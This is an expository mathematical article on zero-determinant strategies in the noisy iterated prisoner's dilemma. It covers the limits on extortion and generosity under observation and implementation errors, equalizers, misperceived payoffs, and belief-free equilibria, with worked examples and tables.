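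An undiscounted player who keeps a running total for the whole game can still enforce exact extortion despite errors. In the example game, extortion with slope 3 means that X cooperates 0.6 times as often as Y. At an error rate of 0.1, X can estimate how often Y has cooperated by adding 1.125 for every good signal and subtracting 0.125 for every bad one, which is correct on average. X then cooperates only when its own total of cooperations is below 0.6 times the estimate. Against a constant defector, random errors occasionally push the estimate up, so X cooperates in about 20 of the first 10,000 rounds. That share tends to zero as the game goes on, and the long-run averages fall exactly on the extortion line. The same method gives exact generosity if X aims for a total of 0.4 times the number of rounds plus 0.6 times Y's total. The impossibility therefore applies to players who discount the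 future or, like every ZD player, have a limited memory.

### From the first proof to the second

Hao and colleagues proved that exact extortion cannot survive observation errors. They wrote out the four equations with κ = P and observed that the third and fourth cannot both hold. This rules out what they called strong extortion, which has κ = P and χ > 1, but leaves weak extortion, which keeps χ > 1 and allows a higher baseline. In the 2015 *Physical Review E* version, they renamed the two "dominant" and "contingent" extortion, because whether a contingent extortioner outscores the opponent depends on how the game goes.

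Their intuitive explanation, that errors make it harder for X to set its strategy accurately, is a little misleading. X can enforce the line with slope 3 and baseline 0.5 just as exactly with errors as without them. Errors prevent X from responding with certainty, but only the lines at the edge of the possible range require that.

Hao and colleagues wrote that the existence of generous strategies in noisy games still needed investigation, but their own calculations already suggested that exact generosity does not survive observation errors. For several error rates, they mapped how far above P the baseline could be at each slope. With raw payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −0.5 and an error rate of 0.06, an exactly generous baseline would have to be 0.79 above P, which is the difference between the expected payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The highest baseline on their map approached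 a smaller value even at steep slopes.

The next papers on the model did not settle the question. In 2019, Mamiya and Ichinose confirmed that the equations have no solution with κ = P, but they gave numerical examples only for extortioners and equalizers and did not examine generous strategies. In their 2020 paper on discounted games, they identified extortion with κ = P and generosity with κ = R only for games without errors or discounting.

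Mamiya and colleagues closed the gap in 2021 by working out which baselines X can enforce. Without discounting, κ has to satisfy

P + [η/(1 − 2η)] × [(T − S)/(χ − 1) + P − S] ≤ κ ≤ R − [η/(1 − 2η)] × [(T − S)/(χ − 1) + T − R].

Both terms in η are positive whenever there are errors, so κ must lie strictly between P and R. Mamiya and colleagues concluded that neither extortion nor generosity can exist under observation errors.

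The lower limit on κ comes from the fact that p4 cannot be negative. If X never cooperates after defecting and receiving a bad signal, e4 is ηp3 and e3 is (1 − η)p3, so X is η/(1 − η) times as likely to cooperate after mutual defection as after exploiting Y. Any positive p4 raises this ratio, so it is always at least η/(1 − η), which is one ninth at an error rate of 0.1. Substituting the recipe's values for e3 and e4 into this condition gives the lower limit. The upper limit comes from the requirement that p1 not exceed 1.

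These limits are more informative than the impossibility result alone because they measure how far X must move from each exact line, a distance that shrinks as the error rate falls. At slope 3 in the example game, an error rate of 0.01 still allows any baseline from about 0.015 to 0.985, so a player who misreads one move in a hundred can be very nearly extortionate or very nearly generous.

### The nearest strategies at an error rate of 0.1

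With χ = 3 and η = 0.1, η/(1 − 2η) is 0.125 and (T − S)/(χ − 1) is 1. The lowest baseline X can enforce is 0.125 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.1875, and the highest is 1 − 0.1875 = 0.8125.

At the lowest baseline, the recipe and the correction for errors together give

(1 − 1.25φ, 1 − 5φ, 3.75φ, 0).

The largest φ that keeps all four values between 0 and 1 is 0.2, which gives (0.75, 0, 0.75, 0). This choice of φ holds the payoffs closest to the line. X ignores its own last move, cooperates three times out of four after a good signal, and always defects after a bad one.

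In this game, a player's expected payoff is 1.5 times the other player's share of cooperative rounds minus 0.5 times their own. If Y always cooperates, X receives a good signal in 90% of rounds and cooperates in 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5% of all rounds. X earns 1.5 − 0.3375 = 1.1625, and Y earns 1.0125 − 0.5 = 0.5125. If Y always defects, X receives a good signal in 10% of rounds and cooperates in 7.5% of all rounds, so X earns −0.0375 and Y earns 0.1125.

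At the highest baseline, the same method gives (1, 0.25, 1, 0.25). X always cooperates after a good signal and cooperates with probability 0.25 after a bad one. Biologists call this kind of rule generous tit-for-tat. Against an unconditional cooperator, X cooperates in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 92.5% of rounds, and the average payoffs are 1.0375 for X and 0.8875 for Y. Against an unconditional defector, X cooperates in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5% of rounds, and the average payoffs are −0.1625 for X and 0.4875 for Y.

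| Strategy at slope 3 | Error rate | κ | X and Y earn, if Y always cooperates | X and Y earn, if Y always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact extortion: (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.2 and 0.4 | 0 and 0 |
| Nearest to extortion: (0.75, 0, 0.75, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1875 | 1.1625 and 0.5125 | −0.0375 and 0.1125 |
| Nearest to generosity: (1, 0.25, 1, 0.25) | 0.1 | 0.8125 | 1.0375 and 0.8875 | −0.1625 and 0.4875 |
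| Exact generosity: (1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2) | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | −0.2 and 0.6 |

Y still gains 0.4 from cooperating because X has adjusted for the errors, but the errors change how much X cooperates overall. On any line with slope 3 in this game, X's share of cooperative rounds is 0.6 times Y's share plus 0.4κ. Compared with exact extortion, the extortioner under noise has to cooperate in an extra 7.5% of rounds against every opponent, which lowers X's payoff by 0.0375 and raises Y's by 0.1125. Compared with exact generosity, the generous player has to defect in an extra 7.5% of rounds, which raises X's payoff and lowers Y's by the same amounts.

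When players misperceive each other's actions, two players who both use the strategy nearest to extortion earn 0.1875 each, instead of the 0 they would earn without errors. Two players who both use the strategy nearest to generosity earn 0.8125 each instead of 1.

### Losing as an extortioner, winning as a generous player

In the two middle rows of the table, the extortioner earns 0.15 less per round than a constant defector, and the generous player earns 0.15 more than a constant cooperator. The generous player earns more because it punishes Y for defections that never happened, and it cannot stop doing so without also letting real defections go unpunished.

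The baseline determines who comes out ahead. Rearranging the payoff line gives

s_X − s_Y = (χ − 1)(s_Y − κ),

so X is behind whenever Y earns less than κ. In the example game this happens exactly when Y's share of cooperative rounds is below κ. The extortioner with κ = 0.1875 loses only to opponents who cooperate in fewer than 18.75% of rounds. The generous player with κ = 0.8125 comes out ahead only against those who cooperate in more than 81.25%.

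Hao and colleagues describe this risk less precisely. They calculate both players' payoffs when Y always cooperates and note that a higher baseline lowers X's payoff and raises Y's. From this they infer that Y could overtake X if there is enough noise. With their expected payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, however, X's lead over a full cooperator is 5(χ − 1)(2 − Δ)/(2 + 3χ), where Δ is the distance of the baseline from P. The lead disappears only at Δ = 2, which is exact generosity, and errors make that unattainable. An extortionate X is at risk from opponents who rarely cooperate, but a full cooperator can never overtake X, because X earns at least as much as Y in every round in which Y cooperates.

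Even a much steeper slope doesn't protect X from earning less than its opponent in examples from Mamiya and Ichinose, who hold the raw payoffs fixed. At an error rate of 0.1, their extortioner with slope 15 earns about 0.11 against a constant defector, who earns about 0.24. At an error rate of 0.2, the extortioner earns 0.20 and the defector earns 0.48.

Hao and colleagues suggest that an opponent who identifies X's strategy could take advantage of the risk and win. This is true if winning means earning more than X. But an opponent who beats X by always defecting earns 0.1125, whereas always cooperating would earn them 0.5125. Only an opponent who cares more about beating X than about their own payoff has a reason to do this. The possibility of being beaten matters more to X, particularly if X chose extortion to be sure of never losing.

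X can still have that guarantee against losing, but only by giving up on cooperation. To avoid falling behind a constant defector in the long run, a player with a one-round memory must never cooperate after mutual defection. As in the proof, p3 and p4 must then both be zero, so X never cooperates again after defecting once. X therefore ends up defecting forever against everyone, unless it starts by cooperating and never stops, in which case it loses to a defector. This applies to all one-round strategies, whether or not they enforce a payoff line. Exact extortion both guarantees that X won't lose and rewards Y for cooperating, but X can't do both when there are observation errors.

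### Is "weak extortion" a good name?

Weak extortion includes every ZD strategy with a slope above 1 and a baseline above P, including both strategies in the middle of the table. One lets X take most of the gains from cooperation, while the other forgives a quarter of apparent defections and usually earns less than its opponent. Without observation errors, the definition would even cover exact generosity.

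Hao and colleagues call all of these extortion because, whatever the baseline, X gains more than Y does when Y changes strategy to earn more. But the name doesn't reflect who bears most of the loss when Y doesn't cooperate, which under a generous strategy is X. Their vocabulary shows this difficulty, since they call the distance between κ and P the "generosity" of an extortion strategy.

At an error rate of 0.1 in the example game, even tit-for-tat is a weak extortioner, enforcing a slope of about 1.57 and a baseline of 0.5. In Mamiya and Ichinose's calculations at an error rate of 0.2, tit-for-tat enforces the same line, with slope 15 and baseline 0.5, as (1, 0.86, 0.14, 0), which they present as an extortioner. The two strategies also lead to the same long-run payoffs for both players when the opponent always cooperates or always defects, so it is hard to see why one should count as extortion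 and the other as simple reciprocity.

"Contingent extortion" is somewhat better because it indicates that X may fall behind, but it has not removed the confusion. *ゼロ行列式戦略とその拡張* (一ノ瀬 and 間宮, 2022), a Japanese-language review of this research, defines an extortioner as a ZD strategy whose line starts at the mutual-defection payoffs and has a slope above 1. It then uses the word for strategies under noise that do not meet this definition, adding in a footnote that these can lose and are known as contingent extortioners.

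Mamiya and colleagues use a more neutral term, "positively correlated" ZD strategies, which means only that the two payoffs rise and fall together. But their conclusion that a player cannot enforce an exploitative or a generous relation under noise is too strong. A player who earns 1.1625 while a full cooperator earns 0.5125 is exploiting that cooperator by any ordinary standard.

The name "weak extortion" is therefore useful for the whole family only if the baseline is given with it. A player whose baseline is near P outscores almost every opponent, but a baseline near R makes the strategy near-generous, and the player then scores less than almost every opponent. There is no natural boundary between the two, though in the example game, X at κ = 0.5 outscores exactly those opponents who cooperate more often than they defect.

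## How much control is left as errors become more frequent?

Errors of any frequency prevent exact extortion and exact generosity, and more frequent errors also rule out the milder payoff lines. In the example game, X can make cooperation the better choice for Y as long as X misreads fewer than one move in three. Above that rate, every line X can still enforce slopes downwards, so Y gets a higher payoff by defecting.

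### How strongly X can reward cooperation

In the example game, the limit comes from how reliably X can return Y's cooperation. A strategy that enforces a line has p1 − p2 = p3 − p4. X's effective probability of cooperating is therefore e4, plus a fixed amount r if Y has just cooperated, plus a fixed amount m if X has. If x and y are the shares of rounds in which X and Y cooperate, then in the long run

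x = e4 + ry + mx, or x = (e4 + ry)/(1 − m).

Each additional round of cooperation by Y thus brings ρ = r/(1 − m) additional rounds of cooperation by X. Errors limit this response rate to at most 1 − 2η, because r equals (1 − 2η)(p3 − p4), and p3 − p4 cannot exceed 1 − m without making p1 greater than 1.

Y pays 0.5 to cooperate and receives 1.5 whenever X does. Switching from constant defection to constant cooperation therefore changes Y's payoff by 1.5ρ − 0.5 and X's by 1.5 − 0.5ρ. The slope is the ratio of the two:

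χ = (3 − ρ)/(3ρ − 1).

Y gains from cooperating only if ρ is above 1/3. Since ρ cannot exceed 1 − 2η, the error rate η must be below 1/3. When η is exactly 1/3, X can at best make Y indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

Mamiya and colleagues derived the corresponding limit for every prisoner's dilemma:

η_c = (R − P)/(T + R − P − S).

Payoffs here and in the formulas below are expected payoffs. The limit is always below one half, and it rises as cooperation becomes more valuable relative to its cost. If cooperating costs 1, X loses control at an error rate of 0.25 when it gives the other player 2, and at 0.45 when it gives the other player 10. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which many papers on the prisoner's dilemma use, the limit is 2/7, or about 0.29.

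Mamiya and colleagues rule out equalizers exactly at η_c in their appendix, but their numerical example includes one there that fixes Y's payoff at 0.5. The example is right, because at an error rate of 1/3, tit-for-tat has the effective strategy (2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3), which is the equalizer of the game without errors.

### The smallest slope and the range of baselines

Below η_c, X can choose among many lines, but not the gentlest ones. Without discounting, the smallest slope is

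χ_c = 1 + 2η(T − S)/A, where A = (1 − η)(R − P) − η(T − S).

As η approaches η_c, A approaches zero and the smallest slope grows without limit. In the example game, the smallest slope is (1 + η)/(1 − 3η).

A steeper line also allows a wider range of baselines. At an error rate of 0.1, the smallest slope, 1.57, allows only κ = 0.5, while a slope of 15 allows any baseline from 0.08 to 0.92. The range is widest for an equalizer, which can fix Y's payoff at any value between

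[(1 − η)P − ηS]/(1 − 2η) and [(1 − η)R − ηT]/(1 − 2η).

An X who wants to come close to extortion or generosity must therefore choose a steep line, which leaves Y little reason to cooperate.

The table gives the limits for the example game. The discount factors in the last column are the smallest at which an equalizer exists.

| Error rate η | Smallest slope χ_c, if δ = 1 | Y's gain from cooperating at that slope | Payoffs an equalizer can give Y | Smallest discount factor δ_c |
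|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.57 | 0.7 | 0.0625 to 0.9375 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.167 to 0.833 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 0.1 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.83 |

The smallest slope rises slowly at first and then very fast, which makes the loss of control look more sudden than it is. X's influence, measured as the most that X can make Y gain by cooperating, falls linearly with the error rate, as 1 − 3η.

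Mamiya and colleagues interpret the rising slope as a sign that X exploits Y more. That describes the payoffs correctly, but X may not have chosen them. At an error rate of 0.3, even a player who wants to share the gains as equally as possible is forced to a slope of 13, because so much of X's cooperation rewards the wrong moves.

### Tit-for-tat under noise

Tit-for-tat enforces the smallest slope at every error rate. It always cooperates after a good signal and never after a bad one, so its response rate is 1 − 2η, the highest possible. Its baseline is always 0.5. If X plays tit-for-tat, X earns more than Y whenever Y cooperates in more than half of all rounds, because X then mistakenly punishes cooperation more often than it mistakenly rewards defection. At an error rate of 0.3, Y earns 0.55 and X earns 1.15 if Y always cooperates. If Y always defects, Y earns 0.45 and X loses 0.15. Y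 therefore earns only 0.1 more by always cooperating than by always defecting.

### Impatience and error together

If players discount the future, the cooperation X returns is worth less to Y because it comes one round later. In the example game, the highest response rate becomes δ(1 − 2η), and substituting it into the slope formula gives the smallest slope. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and an error rate of 0.1, the response rate is at most 0.72 and the slope is at least 1.97.

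For other games, let M be the larger of T − R and P − S, the two amounts that a player can gain by defecting. The results of Mamiya and colleagues can then be written as

δ_c = M/(A + M)

χ_c = 1 + (1 − δ + 2δη)(T − S)/[δA − (1 − δ)M].

An equalizer exists when δ is at least δ_c. Lines with a finite positive slope require δ to be strictly above it.

Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, had already found the limit for games without errors, which is the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). In a donation game, both equal the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit, which is 1/3 in the example. They point out that the first expression is also the discount factor above which tit-for-tat is stable against unconditional defectors.

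If δ is the probability of another round, a discount factor of 1/3 means that the game lasts 1.5 rounds on average. This is the average length X needs to enforce a line if there are no errors. The required average length rises to 2.25 rounds at an error rate of 0.2 and to 6 rounds at 0.3.

Impatience and error have the same effect on the smallest slope X can enforce, but not on the baseline. A patient X who misreads 10% of moves and an accurate X with a discount factor of 0.8 both have a highest response rate of 0.8, so neither can enforce a slope below 1.57. The patient X can enforce that slope only with a baseline κ of 0.5. The accurate X can combine it with any baseline from 0 to 1 by choosing how to open the game, because the first round always keeps some weight in a discounted payoff. With tit-for-tat, the baseline is 0 (exact extortion) if X opens with defection and 1 (exact generosity)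 if X opens with cooperation.

When both disturbances are present, X regains some of this choice through the opening move. At a discount factor of 0.9 and an error rate of 0.1, tit-for-tat can have any baseline from 0.32 to 0.68, depending on how likely X is to cooperate in the first round.

### Why published limits disagree

These limits apply when the expected payoffs stay fixed as the error rate rises. Hao and colleagues held the raw payoffs fixed instead, as did Mamiya and Ichinose in their 2020 paper on discounted games. In that 2020 paper, the smallest discount factor that allows an equalizer is 0.52 at an error rate of 0.1 and 0.93 at 0.2. The later paper by Mamiya and colleagues gives 0.42 and 0.56 for what appears to be the same game.

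Both sets of numbers are correct. With fixed raw payoffs, an error rate of η reduces Y's average benefit from X's cooperation from 1.5 to 1.5(1 − 2η), while Y still gives up 0.5 by cooperating. Errors therefore weaken X's control in two ways, because X returns cooperation less reliably and Y benefits less from it. Without discounting, Y gains from cooperating only if (1 − 2η)² is above 1/3, so X loses control at an error rate of about 0.21 instead of 0.33.

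At an error rate of 0.2, tit-for-tat enforces a slope of 3 if the expected payoffs are held fixed and 15 if the raw payoffs are. At the same error rate and a discount factor of 0.9, Mamiya and Ichinose found no equalizer, whereas X can enforce slopes as low as 3.97 if the expected payoffs are held fixed.

The right convention depends on the situation. If a shop judges its supplier by a month's sales, those noisy sales are both its signal and the source of its payoff, so fixed raw payoffs fit well. Misreading a message about a favour doesn't change what the favour is worth, so fixed expected payoffs are the better choice there.

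The convention does not explain every discrepancy. For raw payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −0.5 and an error rate of 0.06, Hao and colleagues searched numerically and reported no weak extortion with a slope below 1.78. With their expected payoffs, the later formula gives a smallest slope of 1.45. For example, the strategy (0.990, 0.337, 0.603, 0.010) enforces a slope of 1.6 with a baseline of 0.5, so their search seems to have missed part of the possible range.

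Mamiya and colleagues' map of possible slopes and baselines also needs a correction. Its caption lists the expected payoffs as T = 1.5, R = 0.5, S = 0 and P = −0.5, which is not a prisoner's dilemma, because a player exploited by a defector would earn more than one who defects in return. Exchanging S and P would not fully fix this, because with R = 0.5 the smallest slope at an error rate of 0.1 would go with a baseline of about 0.22, whereas the baseline in their text is 0.5. A baseline of 0.5 fits the example game they use elsewhere in the paper, where T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5.

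### What if X misjudges its own error rate?

Suppose X believes that its error rate is 0.1 and plays (1, 0.25, 1, 0.25), the strategy nearest to generosity at slope 3. If the belief is wrong, the line changes:

| True error rate | Slope χ | Baseline κ | Y's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.8125 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 7.3 | 0.73 | 0.175 |
| 0.3 | −27 | 0.68 | −0.05 |

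Overestimating the error rate does little harm. If X never misreads a move, the strategy is exactly generous and rewards Y more than X had planned. Underestimating the error rate is dangerous because Y may then earn more by defecting. X's response rate, 0.75(1 − 2η), falls below 1/3 once the true error rate η exceeds about 0.28, and the slope becomes negative. At a true error rate of 0.3, Y earns 0.66 by always cooperating and 0.71 by always defecting. Switching to defection therefore raises Y's payoff by 0.05 and lowers X's by 1.35.

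If X had known the true error rate, it could have avoided this by playing tit-for-tat, which still rewards cooperation at 0.3. In this game, tit-for-tat gives the strongest possible response at every error rate, so it keeps the slope positive whenever any strategy can, even if X doesn't know the rate. But its baseline is 0.5, far from both extortion and generosity.

X cannot readily correct a bad estimate of its error rate by counting signals. If 80% of them are good, Y may be cooperating in 80% of rounds while X makes no errors, or in 87.5% of rounds while X misreads one move in ten. X's raw payoffs add no information, because in the model they depend only on X's own move and signal. The signals do put an upper limit on the error rate. If 95% of them are good over a long period, X cannot be misreading more than 5% of moves, because at a higher error rate even a player who always cooperated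 would produce fewer good signals.

In other prisoner's dilemmas, a wrong estimate usually destroys the line altogether. The example game is forgiving because defecting gains a player 0.5 whatever the other does. Let T rise to 2, so that defecting gains 1 against a cooperator but still 0.5 against a defector. To enforce slope 3 and baseline 0.5 at an error rate of 0.1, X can play (0.95625, 0.39375, 0.49375, 0.05625). If the true rate is 0.2, the results against three simple opponents are:

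- If Y always cooperates, X earns 1.28 and Y earns 0.58.
- If Y always defects, X earns −0.11 and Y earns 0.45.
- If Y tosses a coin in every round, X earns 0.66 and Y earns 0.55.

A line through the first two results would give X about 0.95 when Y earns 0.55, so the third result is nowhere near it.

The payoffs still stay within a band around the intended line, and its width follows from the averaging argument. If X's estimate is wrong by an amount d, no effective probability is off by more than d times the larger of the gaps p1 − p2 and p3 − p4. The difference between s_X − κ and χ(s_Y − κ) is then at most that amount divided by φ. In this example, with φ = 0.1, the limit is 0.56, and the difference against the full cooperator is 0.53. If X had been wrong by only one percentage point, the difference could not have exceeded 0.06, so X keeps approximate control when its mistake about the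 error rate is small.

### When X fails to carry out its own move

Mamiya and colleagues leave other kinds of error to later work, but the same averaging argument applies to implementation errors. Suppose both players see correctly what happened, but X does the opposite of what it intended with probability f. If X intends to cooperate with probability p, it cooperates with probability f + (1 − 2f)p, which always lies between f and 1 − f. An X that only misreads moves can still cooperate with certainty by ignoring the signal.

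Failures rule out more of X's effective strategies than misreading does. At a rate of 10%, 41% of these strategies remain possible with failures, compared with 64% with misreading. But both kinds of error have the same effect on the strongest reward X can offer. With failures, the highest response rate in the example game is 1 − 2f, where f is the failure rate, and tit-for-tat again achieves it. The smallest slope is therefore 1.57 at a failure rate of 10%, and X loses control at a rate of one third, just as with misreading.

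Failures restrict X's choice of baseline more than misreading does. Against a constant defector, the strategy (0.75, 0, 0.75, 0) cooperates in 7.5% of rounds if X misreads 10% of Y's moves. It cooperates in 10% of rounds if X fails to carry out 10% of its own moves, because each failed defection results in cooperation. The slope is 3 in both cases, but the baseline is 0.1875 with misreading and 0.25 with failures, the lowest possible at that slope for each kind of error. Similarly, an equalizer can fix Y's payoff only between 0.15 and 0.85 when 10% of X's moves fail, compared with between 0.0625 and 0.9375 when X misreads 10% of Y's moves.

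If X has both problems, their effects multiply, so the highest response rate is (1 − 2f)(1 − 2η). When f and η are both 10%, this rate is 0.64 and the smallest slope is 2.57.

### When the payoffs themselves are misperceived

A player can also see every move correctly but be wrong about the payoffs. *Misperception influence on zero-determinant strategies in iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Cheng, Chen and Hong, 2022) studies a game whose payoffs have changed without Y noticing. X knows about the change but keeps using strategies designed for the old payoffs, because Y expects them and might otherwise become suspicious. The mathematics would be the same if X had the payoffs wrong instead.

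Cheng and colleagues prove that every ZD strategy for the old game also enforces a line in the new one if and only if the ratio

(R − P)/(2R − S − T)

is the same in both. The ratio is 1 whenever R + P = T + S, so a change from one donation game to another never destroys a line. It can change the slope, though. Suppose X uses the extortioner (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0) without errors, but cooperation is really worth 1.2 to the recipient instead of 1.5. X still enforces exact extortion, with a slope of about 4.1 instead of 3. If cooperation is worth less than 0.83, the slope turns negative, because Y then pays more to cooperate than X's response gives back.

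Equalizers are more fragile. An old equalizer is sure to remain one only if the new payoffs are the old ones multiplied by a positive number, with or without an added constant. When the ratio differs between the two games, Cheng and colleagues show that the payoffs stay within a band around the old line, whose width depends on how much the payoffs from each of the four outcomes have changed.

X cannot use a strategy that is exactly generous under the payoffs Y believes in and exactly extortionate under the real ones, although Cheng and colleagues suggest a strategy of this kind as one of X's possible advantages. When the slope is above 1, an exactly generous player sometimes cooperates after mutual defection and an exact extortioner never does, whatever the payoffs. X could still use a strategy that Y takes to be generous but whose real baseline is some way below R.

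Hidden payoffs that depend on Y's private choices are harder for X to handle than a fixed mistake. Liu and colleagues studied a game with private thoughts in which X can enforce only inequalities. In one example, the ordinary payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Y loses 0.01 by cooperating with an uncooperative thought and 2 by defecting with a cooperative one. X cooperates with probability 0.602 after mutual cooperation, 0.2 after being exploited, 0.202 after exploiting Y and 0 after mutual defection. They state that this strategy keeps Y's payoff below 1 whatever Y does, and they tested it against 10,000 randomly drawn strategies.

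A random search would probably miss this exception. If Y always cooperates and always has cooperative thoughts, X cooperates in 33.7% of rounds and Y earns 1.01. The strategy would hold Y to exactly 1 if Y's thoughts were always uncooperative. Cooperative thoughts raise Y's payoff by 0.01 in each round in which it cooperates and lower it by 2 in each round in which it defects, so Y earns slightly more than 1 if it almost never defects. X can therefore guarantee only that Y earns no more than 1.01.

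## Are these strategies equilibria when both players misperceive?

A player who can enforce a payoff line may still do better by playing another strategy. Without errors, generous strategies are best replies to themselves, but extortionate strategies are not. With errors, no ZD strategy with a finite slope above 1 is a best reply to itself, however generous it is. Equalizers still are, but only because every reply gives the opponent the same payoff.

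### Partners and rivals

Hilbe and colleagues classify strategies by what they guarantee against every opponent. A partner is never the first to defect, and ensures that whenever X earns less than R, so does Y. An opponent who spoils mutual cooperation therefore always earns less than R. A rival, which they also call a competitive strategy, never earns less than its opponent.

Akin had already described the partners among memory-one strategies for games without discounting, under the name "good" strategies. They have p1 = 1 and satisfy

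(T − R)p3 < (R − S)(1 − p2) and (T − R)p4 < (R − P)(1 − p2).

In the example game these conditions become p3 < 3(1 − p2) and p4 < 2(1 − p2). X's probability of defecting after being exploited, 1 − p2, must be high enough relative to its probabilities of cooperating after its own defections, p3 and p4. The generous strategy (1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2) meets both conditions easily, and so does win-stay lose-shift. Hilbe and colleagues show that two opponents are enough to test any candidate: one who always defects, and one who defects first and then cooperates after every outcome except mutual cooperation.

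If the two sides of a condition are equal, the strategy is still a best reply to itself, but it is no longer a partner. For example, (1, 2/3, 1, 2/3) turns both conditions into equalities. It is the equalizer that holds Y's payoff at 1, so Y can lower X's payoff without lowering its own. Y earns 1 whether it always cooperates or always defects, while X earns 1 in the first case and −1/3 in the second.

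Without discounting, a memory-one strategy is a rival if p4 = 0 and p2 + p3 is at most 1. The extortioner (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0) meets these conditions, as does unconditional defection, which is also a best reply to itself. Tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival without discounting. With discounting, no strategy can be both, because a partner has to cooperate in the first round and a rival has to defect.

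No memory-one strategy remains a partner when X can misread Y, for the same reason that exact generosity fails. But a strategy could fall slightly short of being a partner and still be a best reply to itself, so this result does not settle whether these strategies are equilibria.

### Why near-generous strategies fail

We can infer the answer in three steps from the payoff line and the upper limit on κ that Mamiya and colleagues derived.

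If X and Y both use the same ZD strategy with a finite slope above 1, each earns the baseline κ, which stays below R because of errors.

If Y switches to unconditional cooperation, X earns R in each round it cooperates and T in each round it defects, so X averages at least R.

Y's payoff must still lie on X's line, which gives

s_Y = κ + (s_X − κ)/χ ≥ κ + (R − κ)/χ > κ.

Y therefore gains by switching, so the strategy is not a best reply to itself. The argument holds in every prisoner's dilemma at every error rate above zero. Without errors, it fails only for exact generosity, where κ = R and switching gains Y nothing.

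At an error rate of 0.1, two players who use (1, 0.25, 1, 0.25), the strategy nearest to generosity at slope 3, earn 0.8125 each. If Y switches to unconditional cooperation, Y earns 0.8875. Y gains because it stops punishing X for defections that X never committed, so X sees fewer real defections to punish.

The failure comes from the same incentive that makes these strategies attractive. X responds strongly enough that Y always gains by cooperating. Y therefore has a strict incentive to cooperate even after the bad signals for which the strategy requires Y to punish X by defecting.

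When error rates are small, a player gains little by switching. At slope 3 in the example game, Y can gain at most 0.4(1 − κ) by switching, which is about 0.006 per round with an error rate of 0.01 and the highest possible baseline. Players who ignore such small gains might keep using a near-generous strategy, even though it isn't an equilibrium.

Discounting makes the negative result stronger, at least in the example game. Y's only best reply to a ZD strategy with a finite slope above 1 is then to cooperate after every sequence of signals. But X's best reply to a player who does that is to defect in every round. Such a ZD strategy therefore cannot be part of any equilibrium, even one where the players use different strategies.

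### How much to forgive

Equalizers avoid the problem, since Y can't change its payoff by switching strategies. The best equilibrium of this kind uses the highest target an equalizer can enforce, which is 0.9375 at an error rate of 0.1.

One strategy that achieves it is generous tit-for-tat with the right probability F of cooperating after a bad signal. Let c = 0.5 be the cost of cooperating and b = 1.5 the benefit to the other player. A bad signal makes X less likely to cooperate in the next round by 1 − F, which costs Y b(1 − F). By defecting, Y saves c but raises the probability of a bad signal from η to 1 − η. Y is indifferent when c = (1 − 2η)b(1 − F), or

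F = 1 − (c/b)/(1 − 2η).

At an error rate of 0.1, F is 0.583. A bad signal then lowers Y's payoff by 0.625 on average, and defecting raises the probability of a bad signal by 80 percentage points. The expected loss from defecting is 0.5, which equals what Y saves by defecting.

The table compares this strategy with stricter and more lenient ones at the same error rate. The entries are Y's average payoff.

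| X's strategy | Y uses the same strategy | Y always cooperates | Y always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to extortion: (0.75, 0, 0.75, 0) | 0.1875 | 0.5125 | 0.1125 |
| Tit-for-tat: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Nearest to generosity: (1, 0.25, 1, 0.25) | 0.8125 | 0.8875 | 0.4875 |
| Equalizer: (1, 0.583, 1, 0.583) | 0.9375 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |
| Too lenient: (1, 0.7, 1, 0.7) | 0.96 | 0.955 | 1.095 |

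Y does best by forgiving every bad signal if X forgives less than 58.3% of them, and by always defecting if X forgives more. Two players who both forgive 70% would earn more than two equalizers do, but each could earn even more by switching to always defecting.

Other equalizers besides generous tit-for-tat reach 0.9375. For example, (1, 0.75, 0.6, 0.35) does so with a weaker response that also depends on X's own last move.

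*Behavioral Theory of Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Matsushima, 2019) derives the same condition for players who discount the future. The gap between the two probabilities of cooperating, which Matsushima calls the retaliation intensity, must equal (c/b)/[δ(1 − 2η)]. An impatient player cares less about next round's punishment, so X has to punish more. At an error rate of 0.1, reducing the discount factor from 1 to 0.9 lowers F from 0.583 to 0.537.

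The formula also requires X to forgive less as its perception gets worse. F is 2/3 without errors, 0.44 at an error rate of 0.2, and 0.17 at 0.3. It reaches zero at one third, leaving only tit-for-tat. X has to keep Y's expected loss from defecting at 0.5, so it must punish bad signals more harshly when they are less closely tied to what Y did, even though each one is then weaker evidence of defection. Matsushima points out that laboratory subjects do the opposite and retaliate more when they see more accurately.

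### The same idea in economics

Economists found these equilibria while working on a different problem. Under imperfect private monitoring, a player looking for a best reply seems to need a belief about which signals the other player has received, and those beliefs grow more complicated every round. In 2002, Michele Piccione and, separately, Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki published a way to avoid this in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player makes the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history, so neither needs to know what the other has seen.

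Ely, Hörner and Olszewski named and generalized the idea in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2004). An equilibrium is belief-free if each player's plan for the rest of the game remains a best reply whatever signals the other has received, so a player who secretly learned the other's entire record would have no reason to change plans. When both players use equalizers, their strategies satisfy this definition.

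Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that if players are patient and monitoring is sufficiently accurate, such strategies can reach any feasible pair of payoffs in which each player gets more than they could secure alone. In the example game, one player can earn up to about 1.33 while the other earns almost nothing. Ely and colleagues found that in most other games, belief-free equilibria cannot reach all such payoffs even as the errors vanish.

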